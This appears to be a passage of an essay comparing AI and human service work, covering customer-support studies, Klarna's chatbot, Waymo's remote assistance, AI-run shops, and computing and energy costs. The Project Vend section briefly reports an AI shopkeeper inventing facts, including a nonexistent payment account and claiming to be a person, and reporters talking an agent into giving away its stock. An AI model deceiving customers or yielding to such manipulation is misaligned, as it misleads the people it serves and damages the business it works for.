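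The second experiment replaced the whole policy with people. Ai and colleagues asked ten experienced operators to fold shirts by remote control with a large two-armed robot. The operators had folded shirts with a smaller robot but never with this one, and π0.7 had no laundry data from it. Using the same arms and grippers, the operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7, a network with about 5 billion weights, succeeded in 80%. This is evidence that the body and the controls limit performance at least as much as the lack of a human brain does, and it counts against the architecture reading for this task.

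However, this was the operators' first attempt, and they would probably have improved with practice. Workers with split-hook prostheses can eventually do a lot with poor hands. π0.7 does not learn while it works, so it will not get better at folding shirts unless engineers retrain it.

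## What deployed systems do, and what people still do for them

The researchers had people control the shirt-folding robot for comparison, but companies that sell services combine people and machines because customers keep bringing cases the machine can't handle. A deployed system can therefore serve customers well without matching a skilled person on its own. We need to know what people still do for the system to judge how much its success shows about whether service work requires a near-complete synthetic brain.

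### Customer support

The best-known study of language models in customer support tested an AI assistant that helped human staff. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers as the assistant was introduced in stages, comparing those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to the summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At that rate, 88 workers could do what 100 did before, but a person still took part in every conversation.

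*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that new and less skilled workers gained most from the assistant, while the most skilled were not significantly helped. The assistant may have passed on the best workers' habits to everyone else, which would explain why the best gained little. The study first appeared in 2023, so it concerns early language models. The researchers were academics measuring a product that wasn't theirs, which makes the result more trustworthy than most company figures, but they did not test a machine working alone.

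A later field experiment at Alibaba was less encouraging. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved the interaction between staff and customers but not how often customers' problems got resolved, and that it disrupted how the best workers did their jobs.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and let a chatbot deal with customers by itself. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also claimed that conversations lasted two minutes on average instead of 11, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and that profit would improve by $40 million that year (Fortune, 2024).

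People handled the remaining third of the chats, which were probably harder, so the comparison of times is misleading. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes for an easy chat and 23 for a hard one, and there are twice as many easy chats as hard ones. The person's average across all chats is (2 × 5 + 23)/3 = 11 minutes, but the fair comparison for a machine that handles only the easy chats is 5 minutes.

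The worker-equivalent figure is also hard to interpret. Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026) reports 2.3 million conversations in the first month, or about 3,300 for each of the 700 workers. Miller's *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (2026) reports about 1.3 million enquiries a month and the equivalent of around 800 workers, or about 1,600 each.

Klarna's workforce shrank from about 5,000 to 3,500 by mid-2024, largely because the company did not replace people who left. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that it had cut too deeply, and Klarna began hiring people again for premium support. It kept the chatbot, which Siemiatkowski said that November did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's figure for early 2026 was still above 850 people. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium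 Human Support* describes how the chatbot now takes the easy questions and people provide a "VIP" service. Klarna has also tried recruiting its own customers as support workers who log in when demand is high.

All these numbers come from Klarna, which was preparing to go public when it introduced the chatbot. Fortune reports that Siemiatkowski had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Klarna's partial return to human staff is more informative than its numbers, because the company had good reason to avoid it. The return also fits the simulated banking tests, in which the best models complete only about half of the tasks.

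### The service people actually receive

Klarna's customers may not have had excellent service before the chatbot either. In an essay from 2015 with an update from 2023, Luu, in *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans*, argues that it is a mistake to compare machines with an ideal worker:

1. In many service jobs, bored people work within badly designed systems, so customers receive poor service.
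2. A machine can match poor service without being very good.
3. Companies will also accept a machine that is worse than the worker, if it is much cheaper.
4. Machines will therefore replace many service workers long before they can match a good one.

His evidence for the third step is the automated phone menu, which most companies now use even though it is much worse than the people it replaced, because it is far cheaper. For the first step, he gives a 32-item list of what happened when he tried to book a scan of his painful jaw. The clinic's staff looked for an appointment to scan the wrong part of his head, rejected a form that nobody could have filled in correctly, and twice offered times that clashed with appointments in their own records.

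These are anecdotes, but the argument about who will lose work is a good one. It does not refute the claim about brains, because that claim's standard is a skilled person. A chatbot can do better than the clinic's staff without matching a skilled clerk, who would have noticed the mistake in the form and phoned the dentist. Luu is unsure whether computers will match helpful people in a well-designed system during his lifetime. If he is right about employers, most will never test the claim, because they will stop at a machine that is cheap and good enough.

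The same gap between ordinary and skilled service exists in care. A carer with fifteen minutes for each visit may also miss Rodney's wet pyjamas. In that case, a robot that misses them would be no worse than the care he gets, but it would still fall short of what a skilled carer does.

Luu also suspects that organisations buy machines about as good as their human service. Google automated much of its first-line support, and one customer ran a Facebook advertisement to find a Google employee who would help. Such failures happen partly because the organisation wants to spend so little on the customer, and a more brain-like machine would not change that. Luu would prefer a simple web form to a chatbot or a bored clerk for routine bookings.

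### Robotaxis

Waymo now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, although people often said that driving in city traffic would need general intelligence because a driver has to anticipate what everyone else on the road will do. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that the company operates in 15 markets and that its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, and reports that nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

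Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives rates of 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles the cars had driven in five cities by June 2026, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The difference was especially large at junctions, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury collisions with other vehicles and human drivers would have been in about 404.

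Waymo produces this analysis itself and needs the trust of regulators and passengers to expand. But it publishes its data and methods, and small errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A more serious reservation is that the human figure is an average of all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Even if a skilled, sober driver had half as many injury crashes as the average, about 1.9 per million miles, Waymo's rate would be little more than a third of that.

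Crash rates don't measure everything a driver has to get right. According to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, after three cars drove into an active construction zone and another tried the next day to get round police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway rides in every market that had them and continued testing there with trained people at the wheel.

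In both incidents, the normal use of the road had temporarily changed. Landgrebe and Smith would expect a machine to fail in such conditions. The incidents alone don't show whether it fails more often than people do, because that comparison requires knowing how often human drivers make the same mistakes.

People still help the cars from a distance. When the software encounters something unusual, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who looks at live pictures from the car's cameras. The assistant may suggest which lane to take, according to a document held by the Oregon Legislature. The software can use or reject the advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at two miles an hour, though Waymo says they have done so only in training.

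Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then giving 400,000 rides a week, so this is less than two minutes per ride, even if the assistants are never idle. Human Progress contrasts Waymo's ratio with a former Chinese requirement of about one operator for every three cars.

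The machine therefore does nearly all of the driving, but the small amount of human help may still be essential. If one ride in a hundred needed advice, 4,000 passengers a week would depend on it. People also drive the cars to map new cities, supervise the early tests and deal with the emergency services after a collision.

Even with this help, robotaxis are strong evidence against the view that driving requires a near-complete synthetic brain, because they are specialized systems that do this difficult service task more safely than most people. But a taxi driver's job includes more than driving. A robotaxi can take Rodney to his doctor, but it cannot steady him on the steps outside his house or notice that he has left his glasses indoors.

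### A shop run by a general model

A general model can try a much wider job, such as running a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which versions of the company's language model, Claude, ran shops in its offices. In the first phase, the shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout screen in San Francisco. Under the name Claudius, the model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, using tools to search the web, send messages and keep notes. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop.

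The shop lost money at first. Anthropic then replaced the model with newer ones and gave Claudius better tools and instructions. It also added two more AI agents, a "chief executive" and a designer of custom merchandise. The table lists the main errors and what happened to them.

| Kind of error | Example | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling at a loss | quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost | required research before each quote; showed the purchase cost in the stock records | weeks with a loss became rare |
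| Giving in to customers | offered employees 25% off when nearly all customers were employees | better instructions; an AI chief executive | about 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |
| Failing to learn | brought discount codes back days after planning to end them | customer records and reminders | better general performance; separate effect unknown |
| Inventing facts | told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist; claimed to be a person in a blue blazer | no specific remedy for the blazer episode | the episode ended without a clear explanation |
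| Naivety about law and fraud | was ready to sign an illegal contract for onions | nothing specific; a colleague intervened | persisted in the second phase |

Several changes happened together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a more capable model. Anthropic had blamed many of the early mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and it later found that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Checklists partly compensate for the system's limited memory and self-control.

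The chief executive was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because it used the same underlying model. The merchandise agent did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role. Adding agents helped when they had different jobs but did little when one supervised another with the same weaknesses, which fits Drexler's case for a division of labour.

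*Wall Street Journal* reporters later talked a version of the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Shops routinely deal with customers who want to cheat, so an agent that can't resist them needs a person nearby.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000 to run it at a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, designed the brand and hired staff. Andon Labs' founders helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day and ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale.

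The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that when two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna, the AI manager, was offline and the human employee had no authority to take their money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. The article also describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but did not apply it. It recommended dismissing the employee only after people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

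Luna's staff also do all the physical work and correct its mistakes. One of them said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, while Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance fell to $61,200, which is a loss of under $40,000. One account may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss.

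Andon Labs also put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity, the outdoor-seating permit and the suppliers, but it ordered 6,000 napkins, bought tinned tomatoes that no dish used, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering bread. An Andon employee blamed the model's limited context, the amount of information it can use at once, because old orders dropped out of it (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The café later switched from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which began cutting the excessive orders, according to Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*.

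The losses are weak evidence, since a new boutique paying $7,500 a month in rent might lose money under a human manager too, and Andon Labs did not run a second shop with one. The kinds of error are better evidence, because a competent manager would remember writing an attendance policy and would probably remember buying the napkins. These failures match the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term memory storage. They support the faculties reading for this job, at least for memory, but they don't suggest that the memory has to work as a brain's does.

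Andon Labs has an unusual interest in the result. Its business is finding out where AI agents fail, so an amusing failure is good publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool. But the founders also expect companies to run without people one day. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that one of them describes their vision as automating every part of an organisation.

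### Hospitals, hotels and homes

Robots that do physical service work have lasted longest in narrow jobs. Hospitals have used the TUG, a motorised cart made by Aethon, to carry meals, linen and medicines along corridors on its stored map. The cart saves staff walking, but they still load and unload it, and a nurse still gives the patient the medicine.

The Henn-na Hotel in Japan gave robots a much larger share of the work when it opened in 2015, partly as an attraction. In January 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the hotel had withdrawn more than half of its 243 robots. Talking dolls in the bedrooms mistook snoring for speech and woke guests by asking what they wanted. The luggage robots could reach only some of the rooms, and staff had to answer questions that the front-desk machine could not. Current language models would handle the questions much better, but they would not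 help the luggage robots reach more rooms.

Home robots have to deal with still more variety. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered owners a remote human operator for chores the robot had not yet learned. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried the robot around that time, and a person controlled it during every chore she saw. Remote operation makes an unfinished product useful and gives 1X recordings for training the next version. As with Sanctuary's pilots, the operator provides most of the intelligence, so early sales of such robots show that people want help at home but do not show that a machine can provide it. The arrangement would also reduce Rodney's privacy, since a stranger could see the bedroom.

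### General ability, narrower jobs and human help

Of these systems, Waymo's comes closest to the standard of a skilled person, and it has one of the narrowest jobs. Luna has a much wider job and does it badly. This suggests that narrowing a job matters more than general ability, but the two systems also differ in how much work went into them. Alphabet alone put $13 billion into Waymo's latest funding round, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026), whereas Claudius's developers did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping. A company that spent as much on shopkeeping might build a far better system, but that system would be a specialist.

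A system with more general ability can still take on a broader job. A phone menu can handle only the choices programmed into it, while one language model can answer questions that customers phrase in thousands of ways. This is probably why Klarna could hand over two-thirds of its chats at once instead of building a program for each kind of question.

Helping a machine takes the least labour when it can detect that it needs help. Waymo's software sends requests for advice, so 70 people can support 3,000 cars without watching them all. Luna did not report that it had lost track of its attendance policy, so a person had to notice the problem first. A care robot that could not recognise its own difficulties would need constant watching, which could take as much labour as the care itself. Monitoring one's own thinking is one of the ten faculties on the checklist, and a machine seems to need some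 working equivalent of it to work with little supervision.

Engineers can supply part of this equivalent more easily in a narrow job because they know many of the signs of trouble in advance, though the incident in the construction zone suggests they don't know all of them. In Rodney's house, there would be many more possible signs, including changes in his own behaviour, so the robot would need either a broader understanding of what is normal for him or more help from people.

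Automation works less often than published cases suggest. Companies start with the jobs that suit their machines, and they announce successes more readily than failures. Suppose 100 companies replace staff with machines and 20 succeed. If all 20 announce their success but only 5 of the other 80 admit failure, 80% of the published cases are successes. Andon Labs is an exception because it gains from publishing failures.

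This bias does not weaken a genuine counterexample such as the robotaxi, even if its makers chose the city carefully. But the bias means we can't safely infer from taxis and customer chats that machines will soon manage the jobs companies have avoided, such as lifting and washing frail people in their own homes.

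## What each route costs in computing, energy and money

In 2003 Hans Moravec gave an economic reason for the slow progress of mobile robots. For decades their computers ran only about a million instructions a second, so analysing a single camera image could take hours. Supercomputers were much faster, but their time cost at least $500 an hour, and one controlling a robot would at best have replaced a human driver, whose work Moravec valued at perhaps $10 an hour.

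The same comparison applies to a machine that looks after Rodney. It could be a brain emulation, one large general model, or a set of specialist systems that hands difficult cases to a person. Suppose an hour of a human carer's time costs $20. The routes differ so much in cost that a wage of $15 or $40 would lead to similar conclusions.

### The price of brain-scale computing

Companies rent out accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for neural networks, by the hour. Nvidia's H100, an older but still common accelerator, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the 16-bit numbers neural networks often use. Its implied rental price was $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

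If a machine needs F FLOP/s, each accelerator has a peak of P, the program uses a fraction u of that peak, and the rent is r, then

computing cost per hour = F / (u × P) × r.

Programs rarely reach the peak, so assume that u is 40%. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match human performance, the cost is

10¹⁵ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × $2.95 = 2.5 × $2.95 ≈ $7.40 an hour.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That requires 2,500 accelerators and costs about $7,400 an hour, roughly 370 times the carer's wage. The first machine costs a little over a third of the wage. A machine running at around 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost the same as the carer.

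Other estimates extend the range in both directions. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough, and gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of that time could run a human-level AI at human speed. He contrasts his figure with the median forecast on the website Metaculus, which was then 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| Required FLOP/s | Source of the figure | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
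|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes, for running the brain's algorithms | 0.25 | $0.74 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, for matching human performance | 2.5 | $7.40 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median, early 2023 | 750 | $2,200 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, for spiking neurons | 2,500 | $7,400 |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, for electrical activity within neurons | 25 million | $74 million |

Byrnes uses the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, to explain why copying a mechanism takes so much more computing than doing the same job. The console generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a computer 1,000 times faster. Less exact imitations that were good enough for playing the games had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

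An accelerator's rental price affects the cost much less than the choice of reading does. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius was charging $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At that price, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $11.25 an hour, still well below the wage.

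The fraction u matters more. With u at 1%, about what the CerebroSim simulation achieved, a machine that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $295 an hour. A brain-sized network is therefore cheap only if engineers can arrange its calculations to suit the chips, as they do with language models. People who want to copy the brain's wiring have less freedom to do this.

### Storing a brain

An emulation would also need 100 terabytes of memory to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Nvidia's B300 chip has 0.288 terabytes, so this would take about 347 chips. At the November price of $10.85 an hour each, they would cost nearly $3,800 an hour, even if the emulation needed little computation.

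Byrnes estimates that a brain has learned less than about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which is 8,000 times smaller. A machine that only had to know what a carer knows might therefore fit on one gaming graphics card. Someone copying a brain could use this saving only after finding out which details of the synapses matter.

Companies also spread the cost of a general model by serving many customers at once with one set of weights. Emulations of the same carer could share one stored set of synapses as long as the emulations stayed identical. If one copy learned Rodney's habits and another learned his neighbour's, their synapses would differ, and the company would have to store either the differences or a separate brain for each client. General models avoid this cost partly because they don't learn on the job.

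Epoch AI's *Publications* page describes a new index that compares hardware by memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s. On this measure, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Calculations based on FLOP/s alone can therefore miss both hardware improvements and bottlenecks.

### Costs that come once

Rent pays for running a machine that already exists. Building or training the machine is a separate, earlier expense, and the cost per hour of service depends on how many hours that expense is spread over. A million machines that each work 2,000 hours a year for five years would spread it over 10 billion hours.

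An emulation has to begin with a brain scan. The human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the Wellcome Trust's lower figure of $200 million for a mouse brain, imaging a human one would cost at least $400 billion, or $40 for each of the 10 billion hours. This doesn't include the cost of tracing the neurons or working out how each one responds. Prices would need to fall a long way before anyone attempted a human scan, and they probably would.

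General models are expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a single model cost that much to develop and were used for 10 billion hours of service work, its development would add about $1 to the cost of each hour. Customers in other industries would also use the model and share the cost.

Each specialist is much cheaper to build. Forty of them, at an assumed $1 million each, would add less than half a cent per hour if used for 10 billion hours. If only one chain of care homes used them, for a total of a million hours, they would add $40 per hour. Specialists are therefore best suited to jobs that many employers do in the same way, such as taking card payments, and worst suited to tasks peculiar to one house.

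The cost of training a brain-like network is harder to predict. A person learns for about twenty years before starting skilled work, and running a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine for that long at $7.40 an hour would cost about $1.3 million. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training to running computation is about ten million times higher when estimated from language models than when estimated from brains. He doesn't have a good explanation for the gap. One possibility is that a child starts with much that evolution has already worked out, and a new network does not. If the language-model ratio applied, the $1.3 million would become $13 trillion, so a brain-sized network could be too expensive to train even if it were cheap to run.

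### Energy

The brain uses roughly 20 watts, or 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the 2.5 chips in the cheaper calculation would use up to 1.75 kilowatt-hours in the same time, nearly 90 times as much. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, an onboard computer designed for humanoid robots, is closer to the brain at up to 130 watts. Both Nvidia figures are maximum ratings, not measurements of robots at work, and neither includes the power used by a robot's motors.

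Electricity is a small part of the cost at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chips use about 26 cents of electricity an hour, compared with $7.40 in rent. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s they would use about $260 an hour, so electricity alone would cost 13 times the carer's wage.

Energy use matters more when a robot carries its own battery. Running 2.5 H100s for an eight-hour shift could use 14 kilowatt-hours, roughly a quarter of a typical electric car's charge. Builders therefore have a practical reason to keep a large model in a data centre and put a small, fast controller in the robot, though the robot then depends on its connection for anything complicated.

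Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If H100s used all of that power, there would be about 1.4 million of them, enough to run some 570,000 workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, at a building cost of about $67,000 per worker. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each, the same data centre could run only about 570 workers, at $67 million each. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would improve both figures but leave the thousandfold difference between them.

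### One large model or many small ones

A narrow task may need far less computation than a brain uses. Moravec thought a robot could clean floors or carry goods with about 10⁹ instructions a second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. Byrnes thinks a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play superhuman chess, whereas a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) write in *Just aware enough* that specialised systems are often more efficient than general ones, especially when many people use them. They cite 2024 work by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, who found that general models used considerably more energy than task-specific models for the same tasks. Those models are now several generations old, so the direction of the result is more useful today than its size. Meertens and colleagues add that narrow systems are easier to explain and monitor,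 which could also reduce the cost of human checking.

The case for using small models in an AI agent is that most of the agent's steps are routine. Finding a booking number in an email, for example, doesn't require a model that can do research mathematics. Suppose a small model costs half a cent per step and a large one costs 5 cents. If the small model tries every step and hands the 20% it can't do to the large model, the average cost per step is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 cents, less than a third of the cost of using the large model for every step. The saving depends on the small model detecting which steps it can't do.

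Small models can also be generalists. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. A company could therefore give routine work to a small general model without training its own. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, for as little as 6 cents an hour, although that price may not be available to many customers at once.

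The main argument for one general model is that it spares users the cost of building and maintaining many specialist models. Suppose a specialist costs $20,000 to train and $10,000 a year to keep up to date with new menus, forms and rules. If it saves 4.5 cents per use, it must be used about 670,000 times to recover its cost in the first year, and forty such specialists would need about 27 million uses in total. A national hotel chain might have that much work, but a single hotel would not.

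The price of the general model may also fall while the company is still paying for its specialists. If the 5-cent step dropped to 1 cent and the specialist still cost half a cent, the saving would shrink to half a cent per use. The company would then have to use the specialist two million times a year to cover its maintenance. It would do better to keep specialists for tasks that are very common, need a fast response, or are beyond the general model.

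General models have been getting more efficient at hard problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The April 2025 model produced about 43 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, while the December model produced about 5 million. The newer model's price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell to about a third. On computer-use tasks, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor succeeded 65.7% of the time and took about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure time, not energy.

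### Paying for failures and checks

An hour of computing is worth nothing to an employer if the work has to be done again. The cost of a completed task can be written as

C = a + k + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × W + m × L],

where a is the machine's cost for one attempt, k the cost of having a person check it, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the checker usually notices and a person does the task at cost W. With probability m the checker misses the failure, and L is the cost of discovering it later and putting it right, including any harm.

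The machine's own cost can be very low. A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that, for tasks of a length at which they succeed half the time, the best models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that this share hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. It concludes that cost is not a separate obstacle to automation once a model is capable enough.

That conclusion is reasonable for computing but not for the whole bill. Take a task that costs $10 when a person does it. The machine costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, and each check costs $2. If the checker catches every failure, the total is

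$0.30 + $2 + 0.5 × $10 = $7.30.

The employer saves 27% rather than 97%. If the checker misses a tenth of the failures and each missed failure costs $100, the total rises to $11.80, more than the person working alone would cost. Free computing would then save only 30 cents, while raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would save $1.90.

Redwood's figure also averages the cost of only the runs that solved the task. If failed runs cost as much, the employer pays for two attempts per success on average, so each success costs 6% of the human price. This is still small compared with the cost of the checks.

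Clearer instructions can raise an agent's success rate as much as extra computing does. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a programming agent on five software repairs, using either the original description of each problem or a more structured specification. On one repair, the agent succeeded in 47% of runs with the original description and little reasoning. More reasoning raised this to 99%, and the structured specifications raised it to 99.6% on average. Most of the other repairs succeeded nearly every time regardless of the instructions or the amount of reasoning, so extra reasoning would have been wasted on them. Writing a good specification also takes work.

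AI models still have limited success on whole tasks in real jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. All six together would cost a company much less than a salary, but it would still need the employee.

### The same hour by three routes

The table compares most of these costs for one hour of a person's desk work, but leaves out development costs. It uses 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the emulation, Redwood's 3% of a $20 wage for the general model, and the 6-cent graphics card for the specialists. The minutes of human help are invented, and the zero for the emulation is generous.

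| Route | Computing | Human help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | $7,400 | none | $7,400 |
| General model | $0.60 | 9 minutes, $3.00 | $3.60 |
| Specialists with escalation | $0.06 | 15 minutes, $5.00 | $5.06 |

The specialists' computing costs a tenth as much as the general model's, but this saves only 54 cents, the price of about a minute and a half of human time. With these figures, the specialists are cheaper overall only if they need less than about eleven minutes of human help when the general model needs nine. They may need far less in a narrow job. For example, one remote assistant for every 43 robotaxis costs about 47 cents per car per hour at the assumed wage.

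Physical work adds the cost of a body, whichever route controls it. If a robot costs $30,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, it adds $3 to every hour it runs. If it takes five hours to do an hour's worth of folding, it adds $15 to the job, not counting computing or help. A faster gripper could save more money than a smaller or more brain-like model.

### Whether a given ability is getting cheaper

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast these costs are falling, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger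 and reasoned for longer.

Both trends can affect the same employer. If a hotel's booking system costs $1 per task today, a cheaper model might do the same task for 10 or 20 cents next year. If the hotel always buys the newest model instead, the task might cost between $3 and $18. Falling prices help if the job has a fixed standard, but may not if the employer keeps raising the standard.

Other estimates of the fall are larger. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and its headline figure in September 2026 was a factor of 13 a year. These studies track the cheapest model that reaches each level.

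Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied prices across the whole market for text and code models. Individual models' list prices fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale. Improvement comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass. Zhu therefore used thousands of test scores to estimate how price depends on capability, and calculated that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range from 10% to 59%.

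The result depends on which tests are included. Zhu suspected that some models had seen the questions from six of the benchmarks during training. Leaving out those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it cut the estimated annual fall by more than half under two of the three statistical methods. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

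A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per task. If tokens become 40% cheaper but a newer model uses twice as many, the task costs 20% more. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result for completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data could not establish it. In the revised version, the central estimates range from a fall of 38% a year to a rise of 120% a year, and all are compatible with no change.

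Zhu's calculation doesn't refute the estimate of 13 times a year, because it used token counts from only one date and so could not detect models coming to use fewer tokens. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate. The larger figure is the better guide for an employer who can switch to whichever model is cheapest for a fixed task, while Zhu's better reflects what happens to list prices across the market.

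Hardware rents rose in 2026, so they did not contribute to any fall in costs that year. The rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which rents for the newer H200 rose 160%. The cost of a brain emulation would have risen too, since its builders could not reduce the computation without losing some of the detail they wanted to copy. Users of general or specialist models could offset the higher rents by switching to more efficient programs.

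The price of a task can start to fall, however rapidly, only once some machine can do it. Suppose the first system that can do a particular job costs $50,000 each time. If the price then falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year, the job will cost between $50 and $400 three years later. This could soon make difficult office work affordable. But these price studies cover only text and code. The cost of helping a frail man out of bed also depends on the robot's body, its speed and the person who has to stand by.
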